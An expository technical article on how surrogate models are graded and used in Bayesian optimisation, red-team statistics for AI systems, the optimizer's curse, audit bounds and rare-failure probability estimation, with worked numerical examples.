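# Average accuracy and accuracy where it matters: surrogate models in Bayesian optimisation and in testing AI systems for rare dangerous outputs

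## Surrogate models, average error and rare failures

A surrogate model predicts the result of a measurement that is too expensive to make on every candidate. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov et al., 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 quantities to adjust, with each experiment taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. One of its examples is a catalyst for making hydrogen from water using sunlight. The catalyst has ten ingredients, and even with only six possible amounts of each, there are about 60 million recipes. A chemist can make and test a few of them, fit a surrogate to the results and use it to predict how the rest would perform.

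The usual way to grade a surrogate is to compare its predictions with true results on some test data and average the error. But people who use surrogates rarely care about every input equally. A chemist wants the best recipe, and a safety tester wants the few inputs that make a system do something dangerous. A surrogate can have a low average error and still predict badly on the inputs that matter to them.

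### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model with uncertainty estimates, uses it to choose the next measurement, and repeats. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for measurements that take minutes or hours and depend on fewer than about 20 quantities. *Exploring Bayesian Optimization* (Agnihotri and Batra, 2020) explains it with the example of a prospector looking for the richest spot for gold along a line, who can drill only a few holes. A version with made-up numbers shows each step.

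**Fit.** The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every point a predicted mean and a standard deviation. It needs a starting assumption about how similar neighbouring points are. Suppose the prospector expects the regional average, set to 0, everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The prospector also assumes that two points d kilometres apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at one kilometre and 0.01 at three. The first hole, at kilometre 1, measures 2 units above average. At distance d from the hole, the fitted mean is then 2 times the correlation, and the standard deviation is √(1 − correlation²). At kilometre 2, the mean is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At kilometre 4, they are 0.02 and 1.00, almost the same as before drilling.

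**Score.** An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a choice of where to measure next. A common one is the upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + λσ(x)

With λ = 0, the prospector always returns to kilometre 1, which has the highest mean. With λ = 2, the scores are 2.00 at kilometre 1, 2.80 at kilometre 2 and 2.02 at kilometre 4, so the prospector drills at kilometre 2. Kilometre 0, on the other side of the hole, ties with kilometre 2. With λ = 10, kilometre 4 has the highest score. Increasing λ shifts the search from exploiting what the surrogate already predicts towards exploring.

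Drilling at kilometre 2 gives 0.5, well below the predicted 1.21. Refitting the surrogate to both holes lowers the score of kilometre 4 to 1.85 and raises that of kilometre 0 to 2.95, so the next hole goes at kilometre 0. The process repeats until the budget is spent.

The standard deviation in this calculation depends on where the prospector has drilled, not on what the holes contained. A vein a hundred metres wide, lying between two holes that contained little gold, would therefore change neither the mean nor the standard deviation. Real software also re-estimates the correlation from the data, which helps somewhat, but it still assumes that nearby points are alike. That assumption is usually fine for gold but may not be for rare failures.

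Bayesian optimisation also does not need a surrogate that is accurate everywhere. In one of Agnihotri and Batra's demonstrations, the search found the richest spot after drilling only a few holes, while the surrogate was still very uncertain about a long stretch of the line.

Active learning, which means choosing which data to label so that a model improves with few labels, runs nearly the same loop with a different aim. In the version that Agnihotri and Batra describe, the next hole goes wherever the standard deviation is highest, whether or not gold is expected there. Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini (2023), in *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization*, write both aims as a single minimisation problem. The quantity to minimise is the surrogate's error over the whole domain if the aim is a good model, or a measure of the design's performance if the aim is a good design. They also complain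 that authors often use "active learning" and "Bayesian optimisation" as synonyms, so a paper's title is a poor guide to its aim.

### What the usual error scores average

Take m test inputs with true results yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ. Three scores turn up again and again. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss:

RMSE = √[ (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

R² compares the surrogate with someone who always guesses the average result ȳ. A perfect surrogate gets 1, the constant guess gets 0, and anything worse than the constant guess goes negative:

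R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Log-likelihood takes in the stated uncertainty as well. It is the average logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the surrogate gave to what actually happened. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ it is:

LL = (1/m) Σ [ −½ log(2πσᵢ²) − (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ]

When the outcome is either failure or no failure, and the surrogate gives failure a probability of q, each term is log q for a failure and log(1 − q) otherwise.

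All three rest on a sum with one term per test case, so the location of the test data sets the weights. If the tester draws many inputs from a distribution with density p(x), the squared RMSE approaches

∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² p(x) dx

where f is the true function and f̂ the surrogate. R² divides that same quantity by the spread of the results, and log-likelihood averages a different penalty over the same p(x). A region with 0.1% of the test data gets 0.1% of the weight, however much depends on it.

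A surrogate with lower average error can be worse at identifying rare failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test cases are dangerous and score 1, while the rest are harmless and score 0. Surrogate A predicts a failure probability of 0.001 for every case. Surrogate B predicts 0.05 for each harmless case and 0.9 for each dangerous one.

| Score | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all cases | 0.032 | 0.050 |
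| R², all cases | 0 | −1.5 |
| Log-likelihood, all cases | −0.008 | −0.051 |
| RMSE, dangerous cases only | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| Log-likelihood, dangerous cases only | −6.9 | −0.11 |

A scores better than B on every global measure, even though A predicts the same value for every case and so contains no information about which ones are dangerous. B ranks all ten dangerous cases above all the others.

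The last two rows are examples of region-restricted error, which is the same error computed only on the inputs or outcomes that are relevant to the decision. There are three ways to define the region, and they are not interchangeable.

A tester can mark the region where accuracy matters **by input**, deciding in advance that it includes, say, every question about pathogens. This needs no measurements, but someone must know which inputs could lead to dangerous outputs.

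The region can also be defined by **the true outcome**. In *BioBO*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) searched for genes whose removal most changes a cell's behaviour. They scored their surrogates on all the test genes, then again on the genes whose measured effect was in the top 10%. The top-10% scores were more closely associated with search success than the overall scores were. They could identify the top 10% because they replayed the search on finished experiments, where every outcome was already known. A tester in the middle of a real search doesn't have all the outcomes. Surrogates also need to be scored on harmless cases, because one that predicted failure for everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

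The remaining choice is to mark the region **by the surrogate's own prediction**. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI models, uses every input where μ(x) + βσ(x) reaches a failure threshold. The tester can compute this region at any time, and it covers the cases that a search for failures would try next. It leaves out every dangerous input that the surrogate confidently predicts to be safe. With a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probabilities in the table, B's region is exactly the ten dangerous cases. A's region is empty, so no error can be calculated for it.

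### When the thing under test is an AI system

For an AI system, the expensive measurement is running the system and judging its output. Huang and colleagues note that one output can take seconds and reliable judgement often needs paid human raters or another large model. A full round of tests over several models and datasets can cost thousands of dollars and take days. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts a prompt's score before anyone runs it. Prompts have no physical distance between them, so the surrogate measures their similarity by how earlier models scored on them, or by an embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

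Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) searched an easier space in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in simulated images of an aircraft's approach. Two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, determine each image, and the result is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 otherwise.

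A language model's output is also random. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and define the probability that a judge labels the model's response harmful. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a person. In one example with the same model and prompt, they saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is).

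A failure probability depends on the judge and the way prompts are chosen, as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. The probability also depends on what is counted. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged worse than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Users would encounter the failure rate per response, which Kaur points out can't be calculated from the published figures.

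A surrogate can help with three different tasks here, and the same error can be harmless in one and fatal in another.

One is **choosing the best option**, for instance which of several models or settings to deploy. The measure of success is regret, the true value of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. Prediction errors add no regret if the best option is still chosen.

Another is **estimating a failure probability**, the chance that a case drawn from a stated distribution falls in the failure region, meaning the set of inputs or outputs on which the system does something unacceptable. Here predictions that are too high for some cases can cancel out predictions that are too low for others. Surrogate A's average prediction is 0.1%, which is exactly right, even though A looked useless earlier. Surrogate B's average is 5.1%, about fifty times the true value.

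For **finding individual failures**, B is better than A, the reverse of the previous comparison. A tester who runs B's ten highest-scoring cases finds all ten failures, whereas A's predictions don't help the tester choose which cases to try first. Each false alarm wastes one test, which is tolerable if there are not too many.

Engineers divide the work slightly differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability, but not choosing among systems. Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the probability also accomplishes the other two tasks. That holds for their method, which estimates the probability by building a map of the failures, but surrogate A gives a correct probability without such a map.

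### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications in their own series of operations. They state the rule for n above 30.

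A thousand tests without a failure therefore put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests cannot establish that.

Rarer failures take many more tests to rule out. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A clean run on it puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run 59% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million, so estimating very small probabilities requires other methods. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. They can still rule out more common failures, since 299 clean tests are enough to lower the limit to 1%.

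All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Many prompt sets consist of families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A thousand prompts then count as about 294 independent tests, and the limit rises to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but there is no doubt that the correlation raises the limit.

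The tests also have to come from the same distribution as the uses. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers send, as their makers intended. But without a further assumption linking the two distributions, a test run with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

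A tester who uses a surrogate deliberately gives up random draws to focus on cases that are likely to fail. This might find a one-in-a-million failure in a few hundred tests, but the rule of three no longer applies. If a tester chooses each of a hundred probes based on the last, Kaur counts all hundred as a single trial. Estimating a failure probability from such tests requires correcting for how the tester chose them. The standard correction is importance sampling, in which the tester draws cases from a known distribution where failures are common, then reweights the results to recover the true probability.

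## Mathematical results on choosing with an imperfect surrogate

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 candidate recipes whose true values run from 0 to 1 in even steps. A surrogate predicts 999 of them exactly but predicts 1.1 for the worst recipe, whose true value is 0. If the chemist makes the recipe with the highest prediction, they make the worst one, and the regret is 1, the largest possible.

The usual scores look excellent. The squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21, and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to 83.5, so R² is 1 − 1.21/83.5, or about 0.985. The RMSE is 0.035. The rank correlation, which compares only the predicted and true orderings, is 0.994.

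Another surrogate adds 10 to every true value. Its R² is about −1,197, but its highest prediction is for the best recipe, so the regret is 0.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove more extreme versions of both examples in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. With a large enough pool of candidates, R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the highest prediction belongs to a worst candidate. R² can also be arbitrarily negative while the choice is perfect.

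The surrogate with one bad prediction (the "spiked" surrogate from here on) is also a problem for the obvious remedy of measuring error only on the best candidates. Its error on the truly best 10% of recipes is zero. Its one error is on the worst recipe, and it matters because the surrogate ranks that recipe first.

Measuring error on the 10% of recipes with the highest predictions catches the spike, with an RMSE of 0.11. But it doesn't catch the opposite mistake, a prediction that is far too low. Suppose one recipe is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A surrogate could predict −1 for the valuable recipe and be exact on all the others. The error on the top 10% would then be zero, but the chemist would miss the valuable recipe because the surrogate ranks it last.

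### The two errors that limit regret

A short calculation explains these examples. Let x* be the best candidate, x̂ the one with the highest prediction, and e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) the surrogate's error, which is positive when the prediction is too high. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) = e(x̂) − e(x*) + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)]

The bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest prediction. So

regret ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

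Over-predicting the chosen candidate or under-predicting the best one raises this limit. For the spiked surrogate, the limit is 1.1 − 0 = 1.1, slightly above the actual regret of 1. For the surrogate that adds 10, it is 10 − 10 = 0. Ma and Zhao credit this decomposition to earlier work.

The other 998 errors don't appear in the formula, but a tester can't ignore them, because nobody knows x* before the search and any candidate becomes x̂ if the surrogate over-predicts it enough. Accuracy therefore matters both for the best candidates and for those the surrogate wrongly rates highly, which could be anywhere.

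Another of Ma and Zhao's theorems shows that two surrogates can have the same mean squared error and lead to opposite results. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The first surrogate is too high or too low by 0.1 on every candidate. It predicts at least 0.9 for the best candidate and at most 0.1 for the others, so choosing the candidate with the highest prediction gives a regret of 0. The second surrogate is exact except for one worthless candidate, for which it predicts 3.16. That candidate is chosen, and the regret is 1. Both surrogates have a mean squared error of 0.01.

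A surrogate's numbers can be very wrong without doing harm, but the order in which it ranks candidates matters. Ma and Zhao prove that its choices stay within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if it never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If it reverses such a pair, it chooses the worse candidate from a pool of just those two. Conversely, if its choice from some pool falls more than ε short of the best, it must have reversed the chosen candidate and the best one.

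This condition is demanding because it allows no exceptions. The spiked surrogate reverses only 999 of 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, yet this leads to the worst choice.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study a softer version of the condition. In their setting, the search has to rely on past data, with no new measurements. They define the ranking error as the chance that a surrogate puts a randomly drawn near-optimal design below a randomly drawn worse one, and prove that

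ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (MSE on near-optimal designs + MSE on the rest)

where MSE is the mean squared error and γ is the smallest gap in true value between the two groups. To reverse a pair that differs by γ, the two errors must add up to at least γ, so one of them must be at least γ/2. Either error can do it, which is why the bound includes the error on bad designs.

But this ranking error is also an average. If the top 10% of recipes count as near-optimal, the spiked surrogate reverses a pair only when the recipe drawn from the other 90% is the worst one, which has a 1 in 900 chance. Its ranking error is therefore 0.1%, even though its regret is 1. The bound also needs a clear gap between good and bad designs. If the recipes' values are evenly spaced, γ is 0.001 and the multiplier 4/γ² is about 4 million.

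Lyu and colleagues also argue that training a surrogate to rank candidates works better than training it to minimise squared error. This may well be true, but their proof only compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error.

### The confidence-bound argument

Bayesian optimisation has some protection against these mistakes, because its surrogate also gives an uncertainty. Write U(x) = μ(x) + λσ(x) for the upper confidence bound and L(x) = μ(x) − λσ(x) for the matching lower bound. The search measures the point x̂ with the highest U. Now suppose that two things are true:

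f(x*) ≤ U(x*) and f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂)

Since x̂ has the highest upper bound, f(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(x̂). Subtracting f(x̂), which is at least L(x̂), gives

regret ≤ U(x̂) − L(x̂) = 2λσ(x̂)

So the regret is at most the width of the interval at the chosen point. In the prospecting example, with λ = 2 and holes only at whole kilometres, the interval at kilometre 2 was −0.38 to 2.80. If both conditions hold, the best hole on the line beats kilometre 2 by at most 3.2 units.

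The argument requires only that the upper bound is not below the true value at the best point and that the lower bound is not above it at the chosen point. Under-prediction anywhere else is harmless. Over-prediction elsewhere is also harmless unless it gives some point the highest upper bound, because the search then measures that point and the lower bound has to hold there. If the interval is wide, the search loses one measurement but learns from the result. The argument fails if the interval is narrow and excludes the true value. For example, giving the spiked surrogate an interval of ±0.01 everywhere puts the lower bound for the worst recipe at 1.09, when its true value is 0.

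Since nobody knows in advance where these two points will be, proofs usually require the intervals to hold everywhere at once. If an interval fails somewhere, the search may never reveal it. For example, the upper bound at the narrow vein between two poor holes is too low, so the prospector doesn't drill there.

When the intervals do hold, the average regret per measurement falls towards zero as the search continues. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show this for linear surrogates in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty about similar points, so the intervals at the chosen points can't all stay wide. As a result, the total regret over T measurements grows roughly as √T.

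The intervals also have to come from real measurements. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates worth 0 and 1, for which a surrogate predicts 1 and 0. A program repeatedly records these predictions as if they were measurements, narrowing its intervals as it adds records. The intervals soon stop overlapping, and the program selects the candidate worth 0 without having measured either one.

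Their rule is that predictions may be used to choose what to try next, but any claim about the result must rest on measurements alone. A bad surrogate can then waste measurements, but it can't make the final claim less reliable. The drawback is that if the items on a fixed list have nothing in common, certifying the best one takes at least one measurement per item, so a surrogate saves no measurements.

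### The optimizer's curse

A surrogate can over-predict at the top even without a spike. If its errors average zero on every candidate, the candidate with the highest prediction will still tend to be one it overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value and choose the top one.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that unbiased estimates can't avoid the problem. If i is the option with the highest estimate and j is truly the best, then

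estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

and the last of these averages zero, because nobody selected j for its estimate.

The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. For options worth −2, 0 and 2, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the success rate is 92%.

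Surrogates often screen far more than three options. Ma and Zhao assume errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They show that the average over-prediction at the selected candidate is at most σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), even if the errors are correlated. They also show that this growth rate, √(ln N), is unavoidable in some cases. If every candidate has the same true value and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the average is at least 0.63σ times the point that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability 1/N. For σ = 0.1, the limits and the actual average in that case are:

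| Candidates screened | Lower limit | Actual average | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With a thousand candidates, the over-prediction is already more than three times the typical error, and going to a million multiplies it by only about 1.5.

Correlated errors usually harm the choice less than independent ones. If a surrogate makes the same mistake on every candidate, the ranking doesn't change, as with the surrogate that added 10. Neighbouring candidates often share errors, so a screen of 1,000 similar recipes may behave like a screen of far fewer.

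Disappointment measures how far the chosen candidate falls short of its prediction, while regret measures how far it falls short of the best candidate available. If all the candidates are equally good, the chosen one tends to disappoint, but its regret is zero. If the 1,000 recipes have evenly spaced true values and each prediction has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1, the chosen recipe falls short of its prediction by about 0.25 on average. Its average regret is only about 0.04, because many nearly-best recipes are in contention for the highest prediction.

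*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for randomised experiments, and argues that the right correction depends on which problem the decision maker wants to solve. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction pulls each estimate towards what the decision maker expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the expectations were the same, their order doesn't change, so the correction fixes the reported value but doesn't reduce regret.

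Shrinking estimates towards the prior mean can change the choice when their noise is unequal. Suppose two options each have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The first has an estimate of 1.0 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the second has an estimate of 0.8 with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The correction reduces these estimates to 0.50 and 0.77, so the second option becomes the better choice.

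A Gaussian process applies this pull automatically, which is why it predicted 1.21 rather than 2 for a spot one kilometre from the prospector's first hole. If its starting assumptions are right, the option with the highest predicted mean will, on average, turn out as good as predicted. But those assumptions may well be wrong, and Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from.

The same bias arises when a language model improves itself by proposing changes, measuring them and keeping the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain. When each round uses fresh test data, it is

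overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of a set of standard Gaussian draws, one per proposal. With ten proposals, κ is 1.54. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and half the variance is noise, the winner looks 3.1 points better than the average proposal, but only half of that lead is real.

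Measured gains can be misleading even when there is only one proposal. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 1 point, the measurement noise is also 1 point, and the loop keeps any change whose measured effect is positive. It will keep this change 16% of the time. When it does, the measured effect is 1.53 points too high on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

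The problem has been well known for twenty years but is still common. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler. All but two used a fitted model to estimate a decision policy's benefit in a way that suffers from the winner's curse.

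### What an audit has to check

A team that plans to use a surrogate many times can test it first. A passive audit measures randomly drawn candidates and counts how many fall short of their predictions by more than some tolerance. Call the true rate of such candidates p. Suppose the team then draws pools of N candidates and takes the one with the highest prediction. That candidate can only be badly over-predicted if the pool contains at least one badly over-predicted candidate, so

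chance of a bad choice ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Ma and Zhao construct a case that reaches this limit. All candidates have the same true value, and the over-predicted ones get the highest predictions. With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the chance of a bad choice is 63%. The team could correctly find in a passive audit that 99.9% of predictions are acceptable and still choose badly most of the time.

To guarantee that at most 1% of choices are bad, p would have to be below about 1 in 100,000. Showing this by the rule of three takes about 300,000 random measurements with no bad ones.

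A selection-aware audit needs far fewer measurements. Each round draws a fresh pool of 1,000 candidates and measures only the one with the highest prediction. About 300 clean rounds give the same guarantee. The rule of three applies even though the surrogate picks the cases, because the surrogate stays fixed and every round starts with new random draws. Retraining the surrogate or changing the source of candidates invalidates the result, so the audit is awkward for Bayesian optimisation, which refits the surrogate after every measurement.

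Passing this audit means that chosen candidates are rarely much worse than predicted, but they may not be the best in their pools. For example, a surrogate that predicts 0 for every recipe passes because it never over-predicts, but it gives no basis for choosing one recipe over another.

To check for missed candidates, Ma and Zhao propose comparing the chosen candidate with one fresh random draw and counting how often the draw is better by more than ε. If this happens at rate q, the chance that a pool of N candidates contains one more than ε better than the choice is at most Nq. Because of the factor of N, the audit again needs many measurements. Showing that this chance is at most 1% for pools of 1,000 takes about 300,000 rounds of two measurements each, with the fresh draw never better by more than ε.

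The test is also conservative, since a fresh draw will sometimes beat even a perfect surrogate's choice. For evenly spread values with ε = 0, the limit for a perfect surrogate would be 100%, which is uninformative. Raising the tolerance ε to 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.004%.

Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any audit needs at least on the order of N/ρ measurements, where ρ is the failure rate to rule out. They consider a surrogate that gives its lowest prediction to half of all candidates. In one case, every candidate is worth 0 and the surrogate does no harm. In each of the other cases, one tiny group in the low-rated half is worth the maximum. The auditor can't tell the groups apart without measuring them, so it can only find a valuable one by measuring group after group.

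For N = 1,000 and ρ = 1%, there are 25,000 possible groups. An audit that passes an unsafe surrogate at most 5% of the time, and the harmless one at least half the time, needs more than 11,000 measurements on average. Measuring every candidate in one pool takes only 1,000. So even the best possible audit saves measurements only if the team will reuse the surrogate on at least a dozen pools, and the audit that Ma and Zhao propose requires about 600 pools.

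These are worst cases, and an auditor who knows something about the problem can do better. For example, if similar candidates have similar values, one measurement can rule out many groups. In Ma and Zhao's own tests on real tasks, some surrogates led to bad choices far less often than the worst case allows, while others failed almost every time.

### When a low average error is enough

The theorems show that a surrogate with a low average error can fail badly, but not that it usually will. A low average error does guarantee a good choice when the error can't concentrate in one place.

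The simplest guarantee is a **uniform error bound**. If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the regret is at most 2ε, by the decomposition above. For a finite list, the RMSE provides such a bound by itself, though a weak one. The squared errors at the two candidates that matter can't exceed the total for the whole list, which is N × RMSE², so

regret ≤ √(2N) × RMSE

With ten candidates and an RMSE of 0.035, the regret is at most 0.16. With 1,000 candidates the limit rises to 1.6, which is useless if values lie between 0 and 1, since the regret then can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 with 1,000 candidates, the RMSE would have to be about 0.0002.

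**Light-tailed errors** lower the bound much more. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average regret is at most σ√(2 ln N). For σ = 0.1 and 1,000 candidates, this is 0.37, compared with 4.5 from the general formula. The spiked surrogate violates the assumption because its one error is 32 times its RMSE.

In a long search, a uniform bound can be both stricter than necessary and not strict enough. It demands the same accuracy for terrible candidates as for good ones, and yet Liu and colleagues point out that it still allows a regret of about ε at every step, however long the search runs. They propose letting the error grow with a candidate's distance from the best value f*:

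|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ρ (f* − f(x)), with ρ < 1

This ρ is unrelated to the failure rate in the audits. If the best value is 1 and ρ is 0.7, the prediction for a candidate worth 0 can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.7, and the prediction for one worth 0.9 must be between 0.83 and 0.97. Any candidate worth less than the best has a prediction below f*, so the surrogate always has the same best candidate as the true function.

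This is probably the most precise version of the idea that accuracy matters more near the top. It still restricts the surrogate everywhere, because a bad candidate's prediction may be very wrong but must never be above the best, a rule that the spike of 1.1 breaks.

The condition is hard to use in practice because it requires zero error at the best point, and checking it requires knowing the true values. The proofs also need ρ to be much smaller than 0.7. For one of the search methods that Liu and colleagues analyse, ρ must be at most 1/(16√d), where d is the number of input features. With four features, that limit is about 0.03. An earlier paper, *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023), introduced the condition and left Gaussian processes for future work.

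**Smoothness** rules out isolated spikes. Suppose the recipes lie along a line of length 1, and neither the true value nor the prediction changes by more than 1 per unit of length. The error then changes by at most 2 per unit, so an error of h at one point can only shrink gradually on either side. It therefore adds at least h³/6 to the mean squared error, even if the point is at the end of the line. With a mean squared error of 0.0012, like the spiked surrogate's, no single error could exceed about 0.19, and the regret could be at most about 0.39.

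The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In d dimensions, the limit on the largest error is proportional to the mean squared error to the power 1/(d + 2). Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 100 lowers the limit by a factor of 4.6 in one dimension, but by a factor of only 1.5 in ten dimensions.

Some methods avoid this by requiring accuracy only in a small neighbourhood. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) describes the standard condition. Within a distance Δ of the current point, the surrogate's error must be at most a constant times Δ², and the error in its slope at most a constant times Δ. Halving Δ quarters the allowed error but only roughly halves the available improvement, so small enough steps are reliable where the function slopes. The method then measures the proposed point and rejects it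 if the measurement doesn't confirm the improvement. This leads to a good local choice, which may be far from the best one overall.

All of these arguments also depend on good coverage, meaning test data from everywhere the search might go. If near-optimal designs make up 1% of the test data, the surrogate's mean squared error on them can be 100 times its overall mean squared error. If the test data include no near-optimal designs, the overall error puts no limit on the error for those designs. Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on ranking error that grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the nearest training data. They conclude that searches relying only on past data become unreliable when that distance is large.

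Assuming smoothness is harder to justify when the result is pass or fail, because the true value jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region.

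## Mathematical and engineering results on failure probability

Structural engineers often avoid that jump by modelling a continuous performance function g, such as a beam's strength minus the load on it. They count the beam as failed when g is below zero. The failure probability is the chance that g(x) < 0 when the inputs x, such as wind speed and steel thickness, vary as they do in use.

A surrogate can predict g very accurately on average and still give a useless estimate of the failure probability. Suppose g is 1 except in a failure region with a probability of one in a million, where it is −1. A surrogate that predicts 1 everywhere has a mean squared error of 2² × 0.000001, so its RMSE is 0.002, but its estimate of the failure probability is zero. Testing the surrogate on 10,000 random cases would have a 99% chance of finding no errors.

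The simplest way to estimate the failure probability without a surrogate is plain Monte Carlo simulation, drawing inputs at random, running the true model on each and counting the failures. For a small failure probability P, M runs give a standard error of about √(P/M). Reducing this to a tenth of P takes about 100/P runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025) uses a simulation of air flowing around a wing that takes nearly half an hour per run, so 100 million runs would take more than 5,000 years on one machine.

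Some products need very low failure probabilities. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) gives the example of memory chips. A chip contains millions of cells, so the maximum acceptable failure rate for each cell is between one in a million and one in 100 million.

An older shortcut is the first-order reliability method (FORM). It finds the most likely failing input and replaces the failure boundary there with a flat surface. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and that point is 4 units from the mean, FORM estimates the failure probability as the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 4, which is about 0.00003. This takes few runs, but it leaves out any failures elsewhere.

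The alternative is to fit a surrogate to a few hundred runs and do the Monte Carlo simulation on it, because it can make a million predictions with very little computation.

### Running the true model on borderline cases

Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, showed that sampling a surrogate can give the wrong failure probability however small its average error. In their simplest example, failure means g < 0. The true g is 0 everywhere, so nothing fails, but the surrogate predicts −1/N everywhere. As N grows, the surrogate's error approaches zero, but the failure probability estimated from it stays at 100%.

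In another example, g is −1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. Raising the order of a polynomial fitted to this function reduces the RMSE, but the polynomial still oscillates around zero on the safe half, so it predicts failure for about three quarters of the inputs instead of half.

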